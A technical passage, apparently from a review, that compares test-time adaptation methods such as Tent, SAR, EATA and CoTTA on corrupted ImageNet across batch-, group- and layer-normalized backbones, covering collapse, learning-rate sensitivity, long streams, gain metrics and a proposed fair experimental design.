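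When a stream mixes corruptions, re-estimating the normalization statistics stops helping a ResNet-50, as Schneider and colleagues and Döbler and colleagues found, but it does little harm. Su and colleagues measured an error of 82.5% with re-estimated statistics on a mixed stream, compared with 82.0% for the unadapted network. Poor statistics alone therefore can't explain why Tent's accuracy fell to 2.3%, and its weight updates must have caused most of the drop.

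EATA's results support this distinction. On the same BN network, it reached 26.8% on mixed corruptions, well above the baseline, but only 0.9% with classes in order and 0.1% with single images. A better way of updating the weights can make a mixed stream manageable for a BN network, but it didn't help with the other two. MEMO avoids the problem by resetting after every image, and it scored about 24% on all three streams, but on the GN ResNet-50 it took about 500 times as long as Tent.

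Niu and colleagues also tested the BN network on larger batches of mixed corruptions. Tent's accuracy rose from 2.3% with 64 images to 16.4% with 1,024, which they attribute to more accurate statistics. Fewer updates could explain the rise just as well, because they kept the learning rate fixed while the larger batches cut the number of updates from about 11,700 to about 730. Su and colleagues got 17.5% with batches of 64 by re-estimating the normalization statistics without any updates.

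### How a model collapses

Niu and colleagues studied collapse by tracking a GN ResNet-50 as Tent adapted it to Gaussian noise. At severity 3, the gradient's size stayed stable and the network kept predicting many classes. At severity 5, the gradient suddenly grew and then shrank almost to zero, and the network came to assign every image to the same class. They conclude that some noisy images produce large gradients that push the weights toward predicting a single class.

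The earlier example with one cat and one dog helps explain why the process feeds on itself. Let $d$ be the score for "cat" minus the score for "dog", which is +2 for the clean cat and −2 for the clean dog. Tent's updates affect all images together, so we can represent them as a single offset $b$ added to both values of $d$. If $p$ is the probability of "cat", the entropy changes with the offset as

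$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial b}=-d\,p(1-p),\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}.$$

A gradient step therefore moves $b$ in proportion to the sum of $d\,p(1-p)$ over the two images. If the sum is positive, the step raises the score for "cat" on both images.

| Situation | $d$ for the cat | $d$ for the dog | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption adds 1 | +3 | −1 | −0.06 |
| Corruption adds 1.7 | +3.7 | −0.3 | +0.01 |
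| Later in the same stream | +5.5 | +1.5 | +0.25 |
| Later still | +10 | +6 | +0.02 |

With the milder corruption, the sum is negative and Tent moves both scores back toward their clean values. With the stronger one, the network still classifies the dog correctly, but so uncertainly that the cat has more influence on the update. The offset rises until the network classifies the dog as a cat too. Both images then push the offset in the same direction, and the gradient grows. Once the network is confident about both, the gradient almost vanishes, and nothing in the loss corrects the dog's classification.

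A real network has 1,000 classes and thousands of scales and shifts, so this is only an illustration. But it reproduces the gradient spike without any unusually noisy image, which suggests large gradients may be partly a symptom of collapse. Niu and colleagues also tried clipping the ViT's gradients on shot noise. Capping the gradient's overall size at 1.0 did not prevent collapse, while capping it at 0.1 did but left almost no gain. If a few huge gradients were the whole cause, we would expect a moderate cap to work better.

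### Does layer normalization protect a network?

Although the ViT averaged 47.3% with classes in order, adaptation made it worse on several corruptions. Tent raised its accuracy from 34.0% to 58.2% on motion blur, but lowered it from 6.7% to 1.4% on shot noise, from 15.8% to 7.7% on snow and from 26.3% to 12.0% on frost.

Niu and colleagues ran the same test on ConvNeXt, a useful comparison because it uses layer normalization like the ViT and convolutions like the ResNets.

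| Classes in order, severity 5 | Unadapted | Tent | Corruptions on which Tent helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, BN | 18.0% | 2.1% | 0 of 15 |
| ResNet-50, GN | 30.6% | 22.0% | 4 of 15 |
| ConvNeXt, LN | 47.7% | 29.4% | 4 of 15 |
| ViT-Base, LN | 29.9% | 47.3% | 12 of 15 |

ConvNeXt behaved much more like the GN ResNet than the ViT. Tent helped the two convolutional networks on the same four corruptions: brightness, contrast, pixelation and JPEG compression. ConvNeXt also had the highest baseline of the four models, so starting out robust did not protect it. Since ConvNeXt also uses layer normalization, that evidently isn't what kept the ViT stable. The learning rate might partly explain ConvNeXt's results, since the researchers used 0.00025 for ResNets and 0.001 for ViTs, and ConvNeXt may have needed another value.

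At severity 3, Tent slightly improved the GN ResNet, from 54.1% to 55.4%, and ConvNeXt, from 65.4% to 67.5%, but the BN network still fell from 39.8% to 3.4%. This fits the idea that collapse in GN and LN networks depends on how badly the corruption distorts the predictions, while single-class batches make BN networks fail even when the images are fairly clear.

Even with LN, Tent depends on the batch because it averages the loss over all the images in it. A batch of one class therefore pushes the weights toward that class. Mounsaveng and colleagues found that class imbalance hardly affected the ViT's accuracy with batches of 8 or 16 images but lowered it with smaller batches.

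Mounsaveng and colleagues' single-image results suggest that the GN network's failures come partly from the loss. The method DOT gives more weight to images from classes that the network has predicted less often, but its weights cancel out when the batch holds one image. In that setting, DOT scored 23.9% on the GN ResNet-50, compared with 30.6% without adaptation. When the researchers normalized each weight as though the image belonged to a batch of two, accuracy rose to 38.9% with the same backbone and one-image batches.

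### What makes SAR more stable

SAR adds three safeguards to Tent to prevent collapse on GN and LN networks. One skips images whose entropy exceeds 0.4 ln 1000 (about 2.8, where the maximum is 6.9), because these images often have large gradients and unreliable predictions.

To reach a flat minimum of the loss, SAR first takes a small step in the direction that raises the entropy of the remaining images fastest. It computes the gradient there, then applies it to the original weights $\theta$:

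$$\hat\epsilon=\rho\,\frac{\nabla H(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla H(\theta)\rVert},\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla H(\theta+\hat\epsilon),\qquad \rho=0.05.$$

As a last safeguard, SAR keeps a running average of the entropy and restores the source weights if that average falls below 0.2, since a collapsed network makes every prediction with high confidence. Skipping images saves enough computation that SAR took only 115 seconds for 50,000 images, compared with 110 for Tent.

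Niu and colleagues added the safeguards one at a time on the stream with classes in order:

| Accuracy, severity 5 | ResNet-50, GN | ViT-Base, LN |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy minimization | 24.6% | 47.6% |
| With image selection | 31.7% | 53.1% |
| With flat minima as well | 37.0% | 54.5% |
| With resets as well | 37.0% | 58.2% |

Image selection and the search for flat minima both help the GN network considerably. On the ViT, almost all the benefit from resets comes on snow and frost, where accuracy rose from about 20% to almost 50%. Resets never help the GN network, although SAR still leaves it less accurate than it was without adaptation on four corruptions. On snow, its accuracy fell from 40.4% to 23.9%. Evidently, a network can lose a lot of accuracy without becoming confident enough to trigger a reset.

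A less prominent difference between SAR and Tent is that SAR freezes the last layers of the network. This probably explains why plain entropy minimization scores 24.6% in the table when Tent scored 22.0%. The gap is much larger on mixed corruptions, where entropy minimization in SAR's set-up reached 33.5% on the GN network, compared with 13.4% for Tent. The three safeguards added only another 4.7 points. If freezing explains the gap, it prevented most of the collapse seen with Tent.

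### Long streams

A method that looks stable on 50,000 images may still fail later. Press, Schneider and colleagues (*RDumb*, 2023) built a benchmark called CCC with 7.5 million images per run, or about 117,000 batches of 64. Each image has two corruptions, and from one image to the next, one gradually strengthens while the other fades. They chose the severities so that an unadapted ResNet-50 keeps roughly the same accuracy throughout, about 17% in the medium version and 2% in the hard one.

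On the medium version, re-estimation raised the ResNet-50's accuracy from 17.3% to 27.9%. Re-estimation doesn't accumulate updates, so it can't degrade over time. Tent ended at 1.4%, ETA at 1.1%, and CoTTA at 7.7% despite its safeguard against collapse. Of the earlier methods that update weights, only EATA finished with higher accuracy than the unadapted network.

Press and colleagues then tried restoring the source weights after every 1,000 updates of ETA, which they named RDumb. Resetting loses little accuracy because ETA reached its best accuracy on a new corruption within about 200 updates.

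| Accuracy on CCC | ResNet-50, medium | ViT-B/16, medium | ResNet-50, hard | ViT-B/16, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 17.3% | 42.0% | 1.5% | 22.0% |
| EATA | 35.4% | 38.5% | 8.7% | 8.6% |
| RDumb | 38.9% | 50.2% | 9.6% | 23.8% |

EATA doubled the ResNet's accuracy on the medium version but made the ViT worse. We would expect the opposite if batch normalization were the main source of instability. EATA improved all six convolutional networks in this comparison on both versions, but made all three transformers worse on the hard version.

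Too high a learning rate doesn't obviously explain the problem. Press and colleagues used 0.00025 for EATA and describe their tests on other architectures as untuned, so their ViT probably ran at a quarter of the rate Niu and colleagues used for a ViT. Strengthening EATA's penalty for moving away from the source weights didn't help. RDumb did, so accumulated updates seem to be the cause, although an even lower learning rate might have delayed the problem.

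#### A teacher that stops moving

CoTTA tries to prevent collapse with its slowly changing copy of the network, the teacher, which guides the adapting network, the student. After each batch, the teacher's weights become

$$\theta^{\text{teacher}}\leftarrow\beta\,\theta^{\text{teacher}}+(1-\beta)\,\theta^{\text{student}},\qquad \beta=0.999.$$

The source weights then make up a share $\beta^n$ of the teacher after $n$ batches, which is 37% after 1,000 batches and less than 0.01% after 10,000. By then the teacher consists almost entirely of earlier versions of the student, including their mistakes.

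Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, tested a teacher that never changes ($\beta=1$). They used a BN ResNet-50 with an unadapted accuracy of 18.0% and ran it on a short stream, the usual sequence of 15 corruptions, and a long stream, the same sequence repeated 20 times. With CoTTA's loss alone and a moving teacher, the student reached 27.3% on the short stream but only 7.9% on the long one. With the frozen teacher, it reached 28.8% and 31.3%.

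The complete CoTTA method, which keeps updating its teacher, reached 52.8% on the long stream, the best result of any method tested. Freezing the teacher reduced this to 35.4%. But with batches of 10 images instead of 64, the complete method fell to 3.8%, while the frozen version scored 27.6%. A frozen teacher therefore seems most useful when nobody can predict the stream or tune the method for it.

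With batches of 10, re-estimating the normalization statistics alone still raised accuracy to 26.9%, but Tent ended at 4.7%, so failure with small batches doesn't always come from poor statistics. Smaller batches mean more updates for the same number of images, which gives errors more chances to accumulate.

### Settings borrowed from another network

Many reported failures come from running a method on one network with settings chosen for another. Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues (2022), in *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation*, measured this directly. They chose one group of settings for Tent on a ResNet-50 with its original published weights, then used the same settings on other networks. These accuracies are averages over seven streams, which include videos and class-ordered photographs as well as corrupted images:

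| Network | Unadapted | Tent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original weights | 52.1% | 49.7% | −2.3 |
| ResNet-50, torchvision weights | 53.4% | 28.5% | −24.9 |
| ResNet-50, self-supervised weights | 47.7% | 37.0% | −10.7 |
| ResNet-101 | 54.9% | 53.0% | −1.9 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 62.7% | 53.3% | −9.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 67.7% | 54.0% | −13.7 |

Tent caused the largest loss, 25 points, on the torchvision ResNet-50, which has the same architecture and normalization as the network used for tuning. That network lost only 2 points, although the two sets of weights came from similar supervised training. Re-estimation alone lowered the torchvision network's accuracy by only 3 points, so the weight updates caused most of its loss. Given these results, the ViT's 14-point loss does not look like evidence against transformers.

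Whether adaptation hurts also depends on the method. With settings chosen in the same way, SHOT-IM lowered the ViT's accuracy by 2.4 points, while pseudo-labeling raised it by 2.2. Boudiaf and colleagues propose LAME, which leaves the weights unchanged and adjusts only the predictions, so that images with similar features in a batch tend to get the same class. LAME gained about four points on both the ViT and the torchvision ResNet, but it relies on streams where neighboring images show related things and does not help with shuffled, class-balanced sets of corrupted images.

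CoTTA is a good test of whether the backbone or the settings cause adaptation to fail. Su and colleagues ran it on mixed corruptions, keeping every setting from the ResNet experiments when they switched to a ViT. It reduced a ResNet-50's error from 82.0% to 76.0% but raised a ViT-Base's from 60.2% to 89.3%. CoTTA also failed on the ViT when the corruptions came one after another, with an accuracy of 23.0%.

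Sójka and colleagues adapted a ViT-B/16 with the same unadapted accuracy, 39.8%, and probably the same torchvision weights, but used test labels to choose the learning rate. CoTTA then finished at 41.7%, even after 20 repetitions of the sequence. On the ResNet-50, multiplying CoTTA's learning rate by ten lowered its accuracy from 52.8% to 4.1%. The learning rate can therefore make CoTTA collapse on either backbone, and a suitable one prevents this on the ViT, although CoTTA gains little accuracy there.

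Whether DeYO fails depends more on the order of the corruptions than on the backbone. Su and colleagues found that, on mixed corruptions, it reduced the ViT's error to 52.1% but raised the ResNet-50's by about one percentage point compared with no adaptation. When the corruptions came in sequence, its error was above 90% on both networks.

Most of the instability in vision transformers seems to come from the learning rate and the number of updates. This agrees with the earlier finding that Tent made a ViT worse at a higher learning rate but improved it at a lower one. Press and colleagues provide the main evidence that transformers may also be inherently less stable, at least with EATA on very long streams.

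Adaptation can make GN ResNets worse even after tuning. In Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, Tent harmed one even when it was tuned with test labels and adapted to one corruption at a time. Sójka and colleagues also used test labels to choose learning rates for a small GN ResNet on CIFAR-10-C, and CoTTA still lowered its accuracy from 67.3% to 57.0%. A learning rate of zero would have left accuracy unchanged, so their search must not have included low enough values. But a network that needs such a low rate to avoid harm has little to gain from CoTTA.

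The learning rate is hard to choose without test labels, and the most obvious substitute, picking the settings with the lowest entropy, works badly. In *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (2024), Tent averaged 48.3% accuracy when the researchers chose settings using test labels, but only 16.4% when they chose by lowest entropy. A collapsed network has very low entropy, so this rule tends to select the settings that cause collapse. Choosing by accuracy on the source data gave 46.7%, which suggests that anyone who still has some labeled source images can avoid most of the damage by retuning for each new backbone.

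## How can gains be compared when the baselines differ?

Absolute gain, relative error reduction and the share of lost accuracy recovered can rank the same networks differently, because each measures the gain on a different scale. Choosing a network requires a different comparison, between the most accurate one a user could run without adaptation and the most accurate one they could run with it.

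### Four ways to measure one gain

In the benchmark of Zhao and colleagues, online SAR raised accuracy from 17.6% to 40.9% on the BN ResNet-50, from 29.6% to 42.0% on the GN ResNet-50 and from 33.1% to 62.2% on the ViT-Base. Besides the two measures defined at the start, we can compare each gain with the accuracy that corruption took away. If $a_{\text{clean}}$ is the network's accuracy on clean images,

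$$\text{gap closed}=\frac{a_1-a_0}{a_{\text{clean}}-a_0}.$$

The gap closed equals the relative error reduction when $a_{\text{clean}}$ is 100%. Real networks score below 100% on clean images, so the gap closed is larger than the relative error reduction whenever adaptation helps.

*Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) gives ResNet-50's clean accuracy as 76.1%. If Zhao and colleagues used the same weights, SAR closed 40% of the BN network's gap (23.3 of 58.5 points). They don't report clean accuracy for the other two networks, but we can still put limits on how much of each gap SAR closed. For the ViT, it must be more than 43%, the relative error reduction. The GN network scored 65.9% on images with altered brightness, and its clean accuracy is presumably no lower, so SAR closed at most 34% of its gap.

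| Measure | ResNet-50, BN | ResNet-50, GN | ViT-Base, LN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute gain | 23.3 points | 12.4 points | 29.1 points |
| Relative error reduction | 28% | 18% | 43% |
| Gap closed | 40% | 18% to 34% | over 43% |
| Accuracy after, divided by accuracy before | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

Only the ratio in the last row ranks the BN network first. A ratio can be large simply because the baseline is low. A network that improves from 1% to 3% triples its accuracy but still misclassifies 97% of images. The other measures all give the same order, although the ViT's figures depend on its doubtful 33.1% baseline. Faulty input scaling would have lowered the ViT's clean accuracy too, so measuring clean accuracy in the same run would probably have revealed such a fault.

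The measures disagree more in the experiments of Han and colleagues, who report clean accuracy for each of their ViT-B/16 networks. These are the results with AWS, their own method:

| ViT-B/16 | Clean accuracy | Before | After | Absolute gain | Relative error reduction | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 83.6% | 44.2% | 60.6% | 16.4 | 29% | 42% |
| DINO | 63.1% | 30.8% | 47.0% | 16.2 | 23% | 50% |
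| iBOT | 65.9% | 32.0% | 51.9% | 19.9 | 29% | 59% |

The supervised network and DINO gained almost the same number of points, but the supervised network had the larger relative error reduction, while DINO closed more of its gap. DINO misclassifies 37% of clean images, and those errors count against it in relative error reduction but not in gap closed. So for the same gain from the same baseline, a network with lower clean accuracy closes more of its gap. The supervised network is still the most accurate after adaptation, by almost nine points.

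### Floor and ceiling effects

The possible gain varies by corruption, even within one network. The table shows four of the results Alfarra and colleagues obtained with SAR on a BN ResNet-50 without a time limit, using the clean accuracy of 76.1%.

| Corruption, severity 5 | Before | After | Absolute gain | Relative error reduction | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 2.2% | 30.5% | 28.3 | 29% | 38% |
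| Defocus blur | 17.9% | 28.8% | 10.9 | 13% | 19% |
| Altered brightness | 58.9% | 67.3% | 8.4 | 20% | 49% |
| Pixelation | 20.6% | 58.4% | 37.8 | 48% | 68% |

Altered brightness has the smallest gain in points because of a ceiling effect: the network had only 17 points to recover. SAR recovered about half of those points, compared with a fifth of the recoverable points for defocus blur, where the gain in points was larger.

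Accuracy also has a floor of about 0.1%, the result of guessing among 1,000 classes, so the ResNet-50's 2.2% on Gaussian noise can hardly fall further. Stronger noise would damage the features more without lowering the score much, so two networks that both score 2% may need very different amounts of repair.

The baseline also limits how many points a network can lose. A complete collapse would lower the BN ResNet-50's accuracy by at most 18 points on average, but a ViT that starts at 55.5% would lose three times as much. Losses in points can therefore make a robust network look less stable than a fragile one, even if both fail completely.

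The gap-closed measure works poorly for mild corruptions. If a corruption lowers accuracy by only two points, random variation of half a point changes the result by 25 percentage points. The measure is more useful at severity 5, where the gaps are wide.

### Adapting a network or replacing it

All these measures compare a network with itself, but a user could also switch networks. In Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, the unadapted GN ResNet-50 scores 29.6%, slightly more than the BN network with re-estimated statistics (27.7%). Alfarra and colleagues got 31.5% from re-estimation and 33.3% when they blended in the stored statistics, so switching to the GN network and adapting the BN one seem to work about equally well.

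With gradient updates, SAR raises the BN network well above the unadapted GN network, but the GN network with SAR is slightly better. For a user who can deploy either one, adaptation therefore adds 12.4 points, not the 23.3 points measured on the BN network alone. Switching from BN to GN adds about 12 points without any adaptation.

Whether an unadapted ViT-Base could replace an adapted ResNet-50 depends on the ViT's disputed baseline accuracy. In Alfarra and colleagues' experiments, EATA raised the ResNet-50's accuracy to 48.0%. The ViT would be 7.5 points better if its baseline is 55.5%, the more credible figure, but 14.9 points worse if it is 33.1%.

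A user can also keep the architecture and replace only the weights. Without adaptation, the ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix had an mCE of 53.6, much better than the plain network's 62.2 with re-estimation and close to its 51.6 with entropy minimization. Because the architecture is unchanged, predictions require no extra computation.

#### What adaptation costs

Re-estimating batch-normalization statistics adds almost no computation. Alfarra and colleagues found that Tent took about three times as long as plain prediction, MEMO 54 times and DDA 810 times. DDA uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to clean up each image before classifying it. A ViT-Base needs roughly four times as much arithmetic per image as a ResNet-50. Running a ViT-Base without adaptation may therefore take about as long as running Tent on a ResNet-50, without the risk of collapse.

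A high baseline also makes slow adaptation harder to justify. Sreeram and colleagues consider a system with a hard deadline, where images that arrive while the network is busy go unclassified. If the system handles a share $\alpha$ of the batches with accuracy $a_1$, its useful accuracy is $\alpha a_1$. Adaptation is worthwhile only if

$$\alpha a_1>a_0,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \alpha>\frac{a_0}{a_1}.$$

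In Kojima and colleagues' experiments, SHOT-IM raised the accuracy of the ResNet-50 from 18.0% to 41.2% and that of the AugReg ViT-B/16 from 51.0% to 61.6%. If missed batches count as wrong, the adapted ResNet-50 needs to handle only 44% of batches to match its unadapted accuracy, while the ViT needs to handle 83%.

Sreeram and colleagues tested nine methods on a ResNet-50 under 16 time constraints, including hard deadlines, penalties for delay and a limited total budget. CMF was most often the best method without time constraints, but another method did better in 211 of the 240 tests that imposed them. A gain measured without time constraints may therefore not be achievable in practice.

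The relevant baseline for a user is the best network they could deploy within the same budget. Sometimes that is the network they already have, as when a specialized task has no public alternative. Sreeram and colleagues also argue that training can't cover every shift a network will encounter, in which case adaptation would still have some use even after a user switches networks.

### Do adapted networks fall on one line?

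In *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*, Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested more than 30 architectures and found that a network's clean accuracy often predicts its accuracy after adaptation, which makes it easier to choose a network. Before adaptation, networks with clean accuracies of 92% to 95% scored from 10% to 50% on CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise. After adaptation with Tent, clean and corrupted accuracy lay almost exactly on a straight line.

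Their explanation starts from a simple problem with two classes, in which the features of each class follow a bell curve. Suppose a corruption multiplies the class averages by $\alpha$ and the spread around them by $\gamma$ but doesn't change their directions. Every linear classifier through the origin then satisfies

$$\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{corrupted}})=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{clean}}),$$

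where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts an accuracy into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If $\alpha/\gamma$ is 0.75, a clean accuracy of 93% becomes 1.48, then 1.11 after multiplication, which is a corrupted accuracy of 87%. A clean accuracy of 95% gives 89%.

Kim and colleagues checked whether adaptation creates these conditions by comparing the features of clean and noisy images. They also trained versions of their CIFAR-10 networks with LN and with no normalization. Similarity is the cosine similarity between class averages, and $R^2$ is the share of the variation in corrupted accuracy that a straight line explains.

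| CIFAR-10 networks, Gaussian noise | Similarity | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| BN, stored statistics | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| No normalization | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| LN | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| BN, re-estimated statistics | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The noise changed the direction of the LN features less than that of the BN features, which fits the finding that LN networks often start out more robust. After re-estimation, the BN features were better aligned than the LN features. Kim and colleagues calculated a slope of 0.75 from the features after re-estimation, close to the 0.76 they observed. A real network has more than two classes, so the theory explains the pattern only loosely.

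If the line holds, a user can choose a backbone without labeled corrupted images by adapting each candidate, testing it on labeled clean images as it adapts, and keeping the one with the highest clean accuracy. With Tent, the backbone chosen this way came within one point of the best architecture on both CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C. The line also makes it fairer to compare backbones, because one that adapts unusually well should lie above it, whatever its baseline.

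#### Where the line fails

Kim and colleagues never put BN and LN networks on the same trend line. They ran SAR only on vision transformers, where the trends were less consistent, and most other methods only on convolutional networks with BN. Their results are therefore much better evidence for choosing among BN networks than for choosing between a ResNet-50 and a ViT.

The rule can also lead to bad settings. On ImageNet-C, choosing Tent's learning rate by clean accuracy gave a result 9.7 points below the best available. Networks adapted with very low learning rates also did not fall on the line, probably because they hardly adapted and so kept their high clean accuracy and low corrupted accuracy.

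Robust training is another exception. The ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix has almost the same clean accuracy as the plain one, but its mCE after re-estimation is 17 points lower, so a single line relating clean to corrupted accuracy can't fit both. Clean accuracy may work well for comparing architectures with ordinary training, but it doesn't reflect how much robust training improves accuracy on corrupted images.

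A good linear fit doesn't mean that adaptation has succeeded. On ImageNet images with shot noise, the adapted networks lay close to a line but were still about 40 percentage points less accurate than on clean images.

### What a fair experiment would look like

The first half of a fair experiment would vary only normalization. Researchers would train ResNet-50s with batch, group or layer normalization on the same images, with the same augmentation and number of epochs. The best training learning rate may depend on the type of normalization, so they should choose it separately for each version, using clean images. If the versions' clean accuracies still differed by more than about one percentage point, normalization wouldn't be the only plausible cause of a difference in gains.

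The second half would vary only pretraining. One architecture would be pretrained on ImageNet alone, ImageNet-21k or billions of web images, then fine-tuned identically in each case. Doing this with both a BN and an LN network would show whether extra data mainly removes the benefit of re-estimation or also reduces the gain from gradient updates.

Each backbone would need its own learning rate for adaptation, chosen using the four extra ImageNet-C corruptions from the same number of options, one of which should be zero. Researchers should also report clean accuracy from the same software set-up.

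Results for each corruption matter because the average across corruptions can be stable even when individual results vary widely between runs. When Niu and colleagues ran SAR three times on a ViT with images in class order, the standard deviation was 0.5 points for average accuracy, but 7.4 points for shot noise and 7.1 for snow. Repeated runs should vary both the order of the test images and the random seed used in training, since two networks trained the same way may adapt differently.

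The adaptation runs would take little compute. Three normalization layers with three training seeds each make nine networks. Testing four methods on all nine, with 15 corruptions and five image orders per corruption, takes 2,700 runs. That is about 86 hours if each run takes the 115 seconds that Niu and colleagues measured for SAR on one GPU. Training the networks would take much more compute, especially with billions of images, which may be why researchers usually download them.

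Several existing studies cover part of this design:

| Study | What it holds fixed | What it leaves uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Schneider and colleagues, GN and Fixup ResNets | Training images and architecture | BN weights from a different training run; no gradient updates on the GN networks |
| Kim and colleagues, CIFAR-10 networks | Architectures and training images | One corruption; no entropy minimization on the LN versions |
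| Zhao and colleagues, ImageNet-C | Methods, image streams and tuning procedure | Training recipes and data; tuning on test labels |
| Rusak and colleagues, ResNeXt pair | Architecture and BN layers | One network per kind of pretraining; no LN version |
| Han and colleagues | ViT-B/16 architecture and LN layers | Type of pretraining and clean accuracy vary together; uneven tuning |

Schneider and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison of normalization at ImageNet scale, and the ResNeXt pair comes closest for pretraining. Guha Majumdar and Saha's reporting is a good model because they tested re-estimation, Tent and EATA on identical batches and listed results by corruption and severity. But they used only one wide ResNet on CIFAR-10-C, so their study can't compare backbones.

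Sójka and colleagues isolated the quality of the source model in another way, by adding random noise of different strengths to one network's weights while keeping the architecture, normalization and original training the same. In most cases, the weaker versions were still less accurate after adaptation, even though they had more errors to fix. However, adding noise to the weights may not reproduce what makes an ordinary ResNet-50 fragile, and outdated BN statistics are much easier to correct than noisy weights.
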